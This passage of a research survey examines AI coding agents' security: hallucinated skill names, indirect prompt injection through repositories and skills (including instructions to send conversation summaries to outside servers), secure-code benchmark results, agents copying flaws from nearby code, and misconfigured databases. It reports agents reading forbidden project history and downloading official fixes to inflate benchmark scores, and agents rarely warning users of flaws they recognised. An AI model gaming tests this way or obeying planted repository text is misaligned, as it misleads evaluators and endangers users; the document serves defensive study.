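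Of 5,669 distinct hallucinated skill names, 851 (15%) matched existing packages on PyPI or npm. Models may be reusing package names from their training data, although some matches could be coincidences, since both registries are very large. A match does not mean the package is malicious or that the agent would install it instead of a skill.

### Text that gives the agent orders

A malicious package does damage mainly through its code. A malicious repository or skill can also do damage through text that the agent reads and may obey. Planting instructions in such text is called indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that it works because a model receives its instructions and outside material in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.

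One version of the HalluSquatting attack needed no malicious program. The repository contained instructions for the agent to send a summary of the conversation to an outside server, using tools the agent already had. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss these instructions.

Skills make the problem worse because they are meant to instruct the agent. Yuan and colleagues point out that the same agent can invent a skill's name, install whatever it finds under that name and then follow the instructions it contains. Skills differ from packages only in degree, since package documentation can also contain instructions for an agent.

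A larger experiment tested agents already working in malicious repositories. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code that steals data in copies of 20 real projects and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to install the project and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

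Known attacks through hidden text are still rare. Nakibly and Babo searched the README files of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories for text that people cannot see but agents can read. They found such text addressed to AI in 107 repositories and classified it as an attack in four. But the search covered popular projects, which have little reason to attack their visitors, unlike impostors created to do so. It also covered only hidden text, and an impostor can put its instructions in plain sight.

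### What the vendors replied

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted said the problem fell outside their reward programmes for security reports, which left open who should fix it. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents. Anthropic classed the report as a matter of model output in other companies' products. Cursor, OpenAI and xAI also ruled it out of scope, though Anthropic and xAI gave separate addresses for reporting model behaviour. OpenClaw said its security policy assumes users trust the skills they install.

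Google filed a bug with its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving risky names and checking a skill's details before installation. It added that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because its automated reviews block malicious releases. The experiments used only harmless copies, so they did not test this claim.

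Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, give reasons to doubt that such reviews are enough. They collected ClawHub's published scan results and found that one of its scanners, NVIDIA's skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills, which is too many for the warning to give users much guidance. Another ClawHub scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, scored 0.79 with one underlying model and 0.16 with another on the same collection of real skills. The score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect scanner would get 1.

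### Looking up the address before fetching

Spira and colleagues propose that the harness require a search before any clone or install command, so that the decision to search no longer depends on the model or the user's wording. Their Cursor CLI results support this for repositories. A search still fails when several projects share a name. Agents usually searched when users phrased the request as a question, but even then, 47% to 55% of addresses for one such project were wrong.

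A general web search is much less useful for skill recommendations. Most of the configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested could search and were instructed to, but they still hallucinated names. A search for a plausible skill name returns many pages about the task the name describes, but doesn't show whether anyone has published a skill under that name.

The researchers therefore recommend looking up skills in a verified registry. In a test with four small open models, giving each model a list of ten relevant real skills cut the average share of hallucinated names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But no model recommended the correct skill in more than 16% of cases where one existed. Asking models whether a name was real worked no better than guessing.

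Marketplaces could also reserve the names models invent most often, as both teams suggest. This would block the most attractive targets but leave many rarer ones. Spira and colleagues also suggest that GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same project name. That would conflict with forking, since a fork normally keeps the original project's name.

As with packages, a lookup must confirm that the result is the intended project, not just that a project with that name exists. Users can keep the agent from guessing by giving it the full address from the project's official site.

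## How secure the code is: tests across model generations

An agent that installs only genuine packages can still write insecure code. Researchers and security companies test for this by giving models programming tasks and checking the code for security flaws. In 2026, the best scores ranged from 17% on one test to 73% on another, largely because the tests measure different things.

### Scanning the code or attacking the program

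A static scanner checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it. For example, if a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a database query, the visitor can enter database commands, a weakness called SQL injection (CWE-89). A scanner can trace the input through the code and report that it reaches the query unaltered. Scanning takes few resources and works on a single function, but scanners raise false alarms, miss flaws, and pass code that does nothing because it contains no dangerous patterns.

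The other method is to run the program and attack it. Testers check that the program does its job and then send it prepared exploits, such as a login name that contains a database command. If the exploit returns someone else's data, the flaw is real. This method takes more work because the program has to run and someone has to write the exploits. A program that passes may still have flaws that nobody tried to exploit.

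### The secure-pass rate

The secure-pass rate is the share of generated programs that both work and pass the security tests. If a model writes 100 programs, of which 90 work and 35 both work and are secure, its secure-pass rate is 35%. The same results could also be reported as 39% of working programs being secure (35 / 90), 61% of working programs being insecure (55 / 90), or a 55-point gap between the share of programs that work and the secure-pass rate.

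If six of the ten broken programs contain no security flaw, a test that checks only for security flaws, not whether programs work, would pass 41 of the 100.

### Two early studies

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested GitHub Copilot, which then only completed a programmer's code. Cankurt (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026* that about 40% of Copilot's output across 89 scenarios contained vulnerabilities. Cankurt also gave six recent models 89 prompts each, scanned the 534 results and checked every finding by hand. About one in four samples had a confirmed flaw. The two studies used different prompts, so the drop from 40% to about 25% does not measure progress.

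According to the summary in *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, Perry and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants five short security-related tasks, and those with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code than those without. This is some evidence of amplification, but the assistant was an early one, and *Lost at C* found a minimal effect in a similar comparison. The same summary warns that early studies used toy problems and that their prompts often contained partly vulnerable code, which probably inflated the number of flaws.

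### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has repeated the same test since 2025, using a method described in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Each task is a function with part of its body replaced by a comment that describes what the missing code should do. The model fills the gap without any security instruction. Every gap has both safe and unsafe solutions, and Veracode's own scanner determines which kind the model wrote.

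The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection), with five tasks for each combination of language and flaw. In cross-site scripting, a page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other people's browsers. In log injection, a program writes a visitor's text to a log file unfiltered, so the visitor can forge entries.

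Veracode checks whether the code compiles but not whether it works, so its "security pass rate" is not a secure-pass rate, which counts only code that is both secure and working. The company inspected a small sample by hand and found that code was very rarely secure only because it didn't work.

The average security pass rate hardly changed for a year. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported flaws in 45% of cases, so 55% passed. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) again reported 55%, and the July 2026 report gave 56%. In October 2026, the average reached 62%, and Veracode (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

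Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Some of the six-point rise may therefore come from the choice of models.

Comparing one company's models over time avoids part of this problem, and the results differ sharply between companies. Veracode (2025) scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 49% in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 51%, Opus 4.8 just over 60% and Opus 5.5 73%. OpenAI's best scores hardly changed over the same year. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, GPT-5.5 68% in July 2026 and GPT-6-Sol 73% in October 2026.

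Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the record rose by less than one task in a year. Veracode's October announcement describes 68% as the previous high, but the company had already published a figure of 72%.

### Which flaws have become rarer

Veracode also publishes averages for each flaw. In October 2026, models passed 87.4% of the cryptography tasks and 83.7% of the SQL injection tasks, but only 18% of those on cross-site scripting and 12.6% of those on log injection. Only the cross-site scripting average had clearly improved since July, when it was 15%.

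Vonk noticed that these four figures average 50.4%, well below the overall 62%. Each flaw has the same number of tasks, so the two averages should nearly match if they cover the same models. The 62% probably covers only the 18 newest models, while the breakdown includes older ones going back to 2023. The July report has the same mismatch, with 56% for the 11 new models and an average of 49% across the four flaws.

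The published breakdown therefore probably understates what current models can do. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports cross-site scripting scores of 50% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of two tasks out of 20. The Python score also rose from 70% to 85%, or three tasks, but there was no similar gain in C# or Java.

Veracode attributes the low scores on cross-site scripting and log injection to an "architectural limitation", because avoiding these flaws requires tracing data through an application. Its test cannot establish this cause, since the model sees only one function and Veracode limited its use of variable names that would reveal whether a value needs cleaning. A low score therefore partly reflects missing information, although a cautious programmer might clean the value anyway. An agent working in the full project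 could look up where the value comes from.

### Attacking complete programs

*BaxBench* (2025) is an academic benchmark in which a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each program and then attacks it. *BaxBench* tested 11 leading models in early 2025 and concluded that even the best rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

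*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reports a better result for the 28 scenarios in one framework, FastAPI. Without a security reminder, 26 of the 28 programs worked, and 17 of those withstood the exploits. The secure-pass rate was 61%, with a wide 95% interval (about 42% to 76%) because there were so few programs. The security tests did not finish for five programs, and the published totals imply that at least three of those five were counted as secure.

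The same study shows that the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In another run, an agent received a set of security requirements and used Flask instead of FastAPI. It produced 19 working programs, 16 of them secure. The Flask run had a higher share of secure programs than the FastAPI run when counting only working programs (84% against 65%), but a lower share when counting all programs (57% against 61%).

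The score also depends on how good the exploits are. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) presents a method for generating such tests automatically and uses it to build another benchmark, AutoBaxBench. On BaxBench's own scenarios, the generated exploits marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure as the human-written ones did. The researchers audited all 71 generated security tests and found only one unsound, so most of the additional findings are probably real flaws. Unlike BaxBench's exploits, however, the generated ones did not specifically look for passwords stored as plain text. Because both sets of exploits miss some flaws, a good score on either benchmark is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how much code is secure.

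### Adding features to real projects

SusVibes tests agents on larger projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built its 186 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 100 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the affected code and wrote a feature request for it without security guidance. The agent sees the rest of the project and writes the feature. Functional tests then check whether the feature works, and hidden tests check for the original vulnerability.

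The best agent, SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working and secure solution for 11.8% of the tasks. Of all agent solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure.

Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, ran newer agents on an earlier version with 200 tasks. Compagna then found that some of these tasks are unfair, because their security tests pass only if the code gives the exact error message from the original fix. One agent blocked a malicious input more strictly than the original developers had, but failed because it worded the message differently. Compagna excluded 21 such tasks from the scores, which left 179.

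Some agents also looked up the official fixes instead of working out their own. The fixes were in the history stored in the project folders, which agents read despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the history, some agents downloaded the fixed file from GitHub. SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 copied fixes in 163 of 200 tasks, which raised its apparent secure-pass rate from 1.5% to 64%.

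Even after these corrections, Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest secure-pass rate of the 13 combinations of agent and model, at only 17.3%, or 31 of the 179 tasks. Of its 112 working solutions, 72% were insecure. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced the most working solutions, 151, but only 14 were secure.

Compagna concludes that the choice of agent affects security, but one of the supporting comparisons is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 had a secure-pass rate of 8.4% in Claude Code and 7.8% in Cursor. The difference is one task, well within the two to three points of uncertainty Compagna reports.

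### Kabanov's comparison of four models

Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study reran SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, the study gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

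*The Weather Report*, a summary by the sponsor, Checkmarx, instead presents 24% to 36% as the share of working code that was secure. The two measures differ only modestly because most of the code worked. For example, if a model solves 90% of tasks and 30% of its working code is secure, then 27% of all its answers are both working and secure.

Kabanov also tested ways to improve the results. Telling the models to follow good security practice added only one to eight percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring them to list likely attacks before writing code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. Together, the two steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone.

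In several cases that Kabanov checked, the right defence appeared in the model's planning notes but not in its code. This also suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only cause of such flaws.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What the model writes | Works | Secure, as a share of all answers | Secure, as a share of working answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, October 2026, best models | Part of one function | Not tested | 73% (scanner only) | Not tested |
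| BaxBench, FastAPI run, October 2026 | A small backend | 93% | 61% | 65% |
| Kabanov, July 2026, four models | Snippets and features in real projects | 83–95% | 24–36% | About 25–33% |
| SusVibes, Compagna, best secure-pass rate | A feature in a real project | 63% | 17% | 28% |

All these tests select situations in which a flaw is likely. Every Veracode task can be solved in an unsafe way, and every SusVibes task comes from a real vulnerability. Much everyday code never builds a query or displays a visitor's text, so the results do not support the statement in Veracode's spring update that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities. The tests also do not cover insecure settings in online applications, which can expose data even when the code is sound.

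The main scores also come from prompts with no instruction to write secure code, which is how many people use these tools. The scores therefore measure what the models do by default, not the best result an experienced team could get with its own instructions, reviews and scanners.

Veracode tests single answers from models without tools, while SusVibes tests agents that can read a project, run tests and correct mistakes. SusVibes also sets much harder tasks, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show how much the tools help. *AutoBaxBuilder* tested this more directly and found that a harness slightly improved results on the BaxBench scenarios but did not close the security gap. Agents working in a project may also imitate the surrounding code, an influence that Veracode deliberately excluded.

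### Has security stalled while function improved?

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported that security had "stalled". Its averages supported this at the time, but the October results weaken the claim. Anthropic's leading models improved by 24 percentage points in a year, while OpenAI's best scores stayed near 70%. The best result on this test, however, is almost the same as a year earlier.

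Veracode's comparison is also only weak evidence that AI-generated code has improved more in function than in security. The company measures function by whether code compiles, and the share that does rose from about 50% in 2023 to nearly 100%. Compiling is a much easier goal than working correctly or resisting attack.

SusVibes and Kabanov's study both find that current models produce working code far more often than secure code. The evidence that security has not improved across model generations is weaker. On SusVibes, the best secure-pass rate rose from 12.5% in the original 2025 tests to 17.3% in Compagna's tests, but some of that rise comes from leaving out the unfair tasks, and single runs vary by several points. Lagonsin's account of Kabanov's study gives the earlier models' rate of correct answers but no matching figure for security.

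Stronger models may also look less secure because they solve harder tasks. In the 2025 SusVibes tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands produced 43 working solutions, of which 17 (40%) were secure, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the same harness produced 99, of which 25 (25%) were secure. If Claude's additional working solutions came from tasks that were also harder to secure, its lower percentage does not mean that it writes less secure code on the same tasks.

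A newer model can increase the harm from security flaws by writing more programs that work, even if it makes no more security mistakes than before. People rarely deploy broken programs, so insecure programs that work give attackers more to exploit.

Several of the organisations behind these results profit from concern about insecure code. Veracode's July announcement recommends Veracode's products, and Compagna published through Endor Labs, another security company. Checkmarx funded Kabanov's study, although it states that Kabanov's organisation controlled the design and conclusions. These interests are a reason to be wary of headlines and of figures that rest on a firm's private scanner. But the academic benchmarks, whose tasks are public, also show that much working code is insecure, so the basic finding does not depend on the vendors.

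None of these benchmarks includes people doing the same tasks under the same conditions. SusVibes offers a rough comparison with the original human code, but that code failed by definition, because each task comes from a project that was chosen for a vulnerability its developers later fixed. An agent that repeats the flaw in four out of five working solutions reproduces a known human mistake, but the benchmark cannot show that it makes such mistakes more often than people do.

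## Copying flaws from existing code: an experiment with secure and insecure repositories

The benchmarks so far measure how often agents write insecure code, but none varies the code around the task. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one with secure code elsewhere and one with flaws that the agent could repeat. Every agent wrote secure code less often in the flawed version.

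### The two settings

In the first setting, the agent writes the backend of a web application in a folder next to other finished applications. The 96 tasks pair each of 24 applications from AutoBaxBench with four programming frameworks. AutoBaxBench tests the finished programs by attacking them with exploits. The new application does not depend on its neighbours, so the agent could write it without opening them. Each neighbour has a secure and an insecure version, which pass the same functional tests and differ only in patches that close or reopen particular flaws, such as SQL injection or path traversal. The agents also wrote each application with no neighbours.

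The second setting uses five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. Each of the 20 tasks centres on a known memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can use such flaws to crash a program and sometimes take it over. The researchers cut out the code around the flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap from a description that did not mention security. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project to make a secure and an insecure version of the project.

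To check the result, the researchers built the project and fed it an input known to trigger the original flaw. An attempt passed if the project built and did not crash. This test is narrower than the one for web applications because it does not check whether the new code works as intended or contains other flaws. They did confirm that their edits elsewhere neither caused nor prevented the crash.

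The C and C++ tasks were drawn from 1,507 recorded flaws. Of these, 804 had a fix confined to one function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20. The results therefore apply to places where a flaw is possible and the agent has similar code to copy, not to programming work in general.

Claude Opus 5 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only the C and C++ tasks.

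### A missing bounds check

One task comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. A file on a card has a numeric address, which OpenSC stores in a fixed-size array. The agent had to write code that copies the parent folder's address into the array, adds two bytes to identify the new file, and increases that identifier until it finds one not in use. If the parent's address already fills the array, the extra bytes are written past its end. A bounds check prevents this by stopping with an error when there is no room for them.

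OpenSC's code for another kind of smart card, MyEID, does almost the same job. That code contains the bounds check in the secure version of the project but not in the insecure one.

In the two published runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused the MyEID code. In the insecure project, the code it copied lacked the check, and the test input crashed the program. In the secure project, it wrote that it was copying the block "verbatim", and the copied check prevented the crash.

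The agent seems to have followed the same procedure both times, so its success in the secure project is not evidence that it considered whether the array could overflow. The transcripts do not show whether it did, because its internal reasoning is encrypted.

### How much the surrounding code mattered

The table shows how neighbouring applications changed the secure-pass rate for web backends, in percentage points compared with having no neighbours. The figures for Claude Opus 5 with secure neighbours and GPT-5.6 Sol with insecure ones are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

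| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent attempted each task three times, for 288 runs per condition. The declines in the first column are only about 6 to 13 runs per agent, so any one of them could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because all three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones. Both effects grew for every agent when the researchers asked agents to follow the existing style and increased the number of neighbours from one to five.

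The C and C++ results are much clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Across the five agents, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, but even the smallest gap is substantial.

The 3.4-point average compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the 35.4-point average compares insecure surroundings with secure ones. The web backend figure comparable to the 35.4 points is 7.8 points. The C and C++ tasks had no neutral version because the agent needs the surrounding project to do the work, so it is unclear how much of the 35.4 points is harm from bad examples and how much is help from good ones.

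That still leaves a large difference between the settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when the task requires them to use existing code. The researchers also chose the C and C++ tasks because the projects contained close matches, which probably made copying easier.

Agents appear to copy specific insecure patterns from existing code rather than adopt a project's general standard of security. When the existing code contained only types of flaw that could not occur in the new application, the effects on the agents' code were small and inconsistent. When the experiment introduced one type of flaw at a time, agents mainly repeated that type, most noticeably for poorly protected passwords, path traversal and cross-site scripting.

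### Style, caution and security instructions

Developers often ask agents to follow a project's style, and in this experiment that instruction made agents more likely to repeat flaws. On the web tasks, it doubled GLM 5.3's decline with insecure surrounding code from 4.5 to 9.0 points. On the C and C++ tasks, it widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

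A second instruction told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. It narrowed the C and C++ gap for every agent, but its effect on the web tasks varied. Claude Opus 5 did as well with insecure neighbouring code as with none, GLM 5.3 recovered part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than without the instruction.

Telling agents to be careful also had a drawback, because they gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on existing code in general, whether it was secure or not. To benefit from a warning and still use the good examples, an agent must judge whether each pattern is secure, and the warning includes no guidance on how to do that.

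The third instruction was to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, with no mention of existing code. It substantially improved web applications written without neighbouring code. Adding secure neighbouring code then brought little or no further improvement, while insecure neighbouring code still did some harm.

On the C and C++ tasks, the security instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate to 100% in secure projects and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones. The security instruction narrowed the gap more than the warning did for both Claude models and GLM 5.3, while the warning worked better for the two OpenAI models.

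Like the reminders during setup tasks, these instructions help, but the model may not follow them. A developer who asks an agent to match the existing style should at least add a security instruction, and preferably also fix known flaws in the code the agent is likely to copy.

### Recognising a flaw without avoiding it

The agents could often identify the flaws they had just copied. The researchers asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to review their own flawed C and C++ code for bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of reviews, with individual rates from 64.2% to 75.8%.

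These rates come from small samples. The percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra imply about 33 flawed programs each. GLM 5.3 found 23 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 83% for its detection rate. The researchers also did not ask for reviews of secure code, so they could not measure false alarms, which matter because an agent that lists many possible bugs will sometimes include the right one.

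Agents rarely mentioned the flaw when they weren't asked for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its flawed C and C++ attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9% of its own. The other three agents never did.

Models writing code outside an existing project also produce flaws that they can recognise in review. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review the security of 89 of their own programs, all of which a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. Copying existing code therefore cannot be the only reason models write such flaws.

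*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls this the "knowledge–actuation gap": models usually have the relevant security knowledge but often fail to apply it in working code. Its examples include failures by a model fine-tuned for security.

One likely explanation is that the agent looks for mistakes when asked to review code, but focuses on making the feature work when asked to write one. This suggests that a separate review could catch many flaws before anyone accepts the code, although roughly 30% would remain even if the agent correctly fixed everything it recognised. Recognising a flaw afterwards does not show that the agent knew about it while writing the code.

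### Whether to trust the agents' explanations

The researchers also asked the three agents why they had written the code as they did. In 76.5% of cases, the agents said they had followed other code in the project that contained a similar flaw.

Such an explanation may be a plausible story produced afterwards. The agent can see from the earlier conversation that its code resembles another function, and it could cite that resemblance even if something else, such as a pattern learned in training, had caused the choice.

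*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations help predict their later answers. For instance, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. Across 18 models, explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between predictions made without them and perfect predictions. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models were wrong after reading them.

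Those tests used short classification questions, so the percentages do not apply to programming. The results suggest that explanations contain useful information but are not reliable enough to establish what caused a particular flaw.

The experiment itself provides the stronger evidence for copying, because changing the surrounding code changed the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of its attempts in insecure projects and 9% in secure ones. About 84% of its failures in the insecure projects would therefore probably not have occurred in the secure ones (49 points of the 58). The researchers did not ask GPT-5.6 Sol for explanations, but the figure is broadly consistent with the other agents' explanations.

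Agents might also have remembered the original projects from training. References to recalling the original code appeared in 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download or otherwise retrieve it in half of its runs. The downloads failed because the agents had no internet access. Memory may have affected the scores, but it cannot easily explain the gap, since each pair used the same project and task.

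### Earlier evidence from code completion and from people

The effect is older than coding agents. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, their 2021 study of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues had the tool complete a database function. Without another database function as an example, 6 of 25 valid completions were vulnerable to SQL injection. Adding a secure function above the incomplete one reduced this to 0 of 18, and adding a vulnerable one raised it to 17 of 18. These results come from a single scenario.

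Bugs in the surrounding code can also make completions less likely to work. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that one potential bug cut an early model's pass rate by more than half. Defective code can cause problems even in comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Copilot and Cursor produced more defects when comments contained defective code, and telling them to ignore that code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. Most of these defects were not security flaws.

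Agents differ from these tools because they choose which files to read. A developer may not know which example an agent has used.

People copy insecure examples too. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) found security-related code from the programming forum in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Mazurek) gives more direct evidence from a laboratory study of 54 Android developers. Those allowed to use only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those allowed to use only official documentation or books.

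One early comparison suggests that a model may not repeat every human mistake. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare and Nagappan (2022) recreated situations where people had introduced flaws into C and C++ projects. Copilot repeated the original flaw about 33% of the time and produced the later fix about 25% of the time. They conclude that Copilot is not as bad as people at introducing vulnerabilities, but they chose only situations where people had failed.

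Nobody has given human developers the ETH tasks, so the study has no human baseline.

### How copied flaws could accumulate

Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could steadily make projects less secure, because they serve as examples for later code. However, they tested only one step of this process.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results allow a rough illustration. Suppose that a share *s* of the similar code in a project is flawed, and count every failed attempt as a flaw. The agent failed 9% of the time when all the similar code was secure and 58% when it was all insecure. If the failure rate rises in a straight line between those two points, the share of new code that is flawed is:

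0.09 + 0.49*s*

The project's flaw rate stops changing when new code is flawed as often as existing code, which happens at *s* = 0.09 / 0.51, or about 18%. A project below that rate gets worse because the agent's code is flawed more often than the existing code, and a project above it improves for the opposite reason.

The next table shows how the share would change if the agent wrote all the new code and nobody fixed or removed old code.

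| Share flawed at the start | After the amount of similar code doubles | After it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 40% | 33% | 25% |

The share of functions that are flawed can fall even as the number of flawed functions grows. A project that starts with 40 flawed functions out of 100 would have about 67 out of 200 after doubling in size.

The result depends heavily on assuming a straight line between the only two points the study measured. If an agent instead copied whichever pattern was more common, projects with mostly secure examples would settle near 9%, and those with mostly flawed ones near 58%.

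Counting every failure as a flaw also overstates the risk. Some failed attempts may have run out of time or not built, and developers would be unlikely to accept them. The 18% applies only to code resembling these 20 tasks, where a serious flaw was possible.

Better instructions could change the outcome. With the security instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 0% in secure surroundings and 32% in insecure ones. The formula then becomes 0.32*s*, and the share of flawed code gradually falls towards zero. The true failure rate in secure surroundings is probably above zero, so the share would settle at a low level rather than zero.

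A review step could have a similar effect. If it removed 70% of new flaws regardless of the surrounding code, the original formula would settle near 3% instead of 18%. This assumes that the agent fixes what it finds without introducing new flaws, which the ETH study did not test.

*SWE-chat* (2026) scanned commits from real coding sessions and found that they introduced more vulnerabilities than they fixed, whether people, agents or both had written the code. "Vibe-coded" commits, where the user leaves the coding to the agent, introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written only by people. This is some evidence that agents amplify insecure habits, but the rates may also differ because users give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves.

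The closest test of agents building on their own code measured whether the code worked rather than whether it was secure. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks in 50 Python projects. Each later task was run once on the original developers' code and once on the agent's own earlier changes. The share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own work. In one case, an agent reused its earlier faulty logic and failed a task that it had solved when starting from the developers' code.

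The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier code passed all the previous tests and had not already solved the next task. Good tests may therefore stop many functional mistakes from accumulating. They offer less protection against a missing bounds check, because a program without one works normally until an input is too long.

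## Weak settings in applications built with AI and put online

An application can expose its users' data even when its code works as intended, if a setting that should limit access is missing or too loose. The problem is similar to the opened file permissions in the setup tasks, but here anyone on the internet can exploit it. People with little programming experience now use agents to build applications and put them online within days, often without anyone checking these settings.

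### How a missing rule exposes a database

Suppose a developer asks an agent for an online shop where customers can save their home addresses. The agent stores the addresses in Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets a web page query them directly. The page needs a key to reach the database, so the agent puts Supabase's public key in the page's code, where any visitor can find it. Supabase intends this key to be public, and it only identifies the project.

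Row-level rules, which Supabase calls row-level security, control which records a visitor may read or change. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives a typical rule for reading, `user_id = auth.uid()`, which makes the database return only the rows whose recorded owner is the signed-in visitor. If nobody turned the rules on, the database skips this check, and a stranger can copy the key from the page and retrieve every row, including every customer's address.

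| Setting on the address table | A customer opens her own page | A stranger requests every row |
|---|---|---|
| Rules off | She sees her address | The stranger gets every address |
| Rules on, but none written | She sees nothing | The stranger gets nothing |
| Rule `user_id = auth.uid()` | She sees her address | The stranger gets nothing |
| Rule that is always true | She sees her address | The stranger gets every address |

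An ordinary functional test signs in as a customer and checks that her address appears. It passes when the database rule is correct, but also when rules are turned off or the rule is always true. It fails only when rules are turned on but nobody has written one, which is a safe setting. An agent that stops once the page loads could therefore leave an unsafe setting in place. To catch the problem, a test must also request another customer's address, or request addresses without signing in, and check that the database refuses.

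### Applications built with Lovable

Lovable is a platform whose agent builds complete web applications from a description. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding weak row-level rules in many of these applications. On 20 March 2025, Palmer altered a query that Linkable, a site built with Lovable, was sending to its database, and received the whole user table, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but an engineer at another company independently published the same weakness in April.

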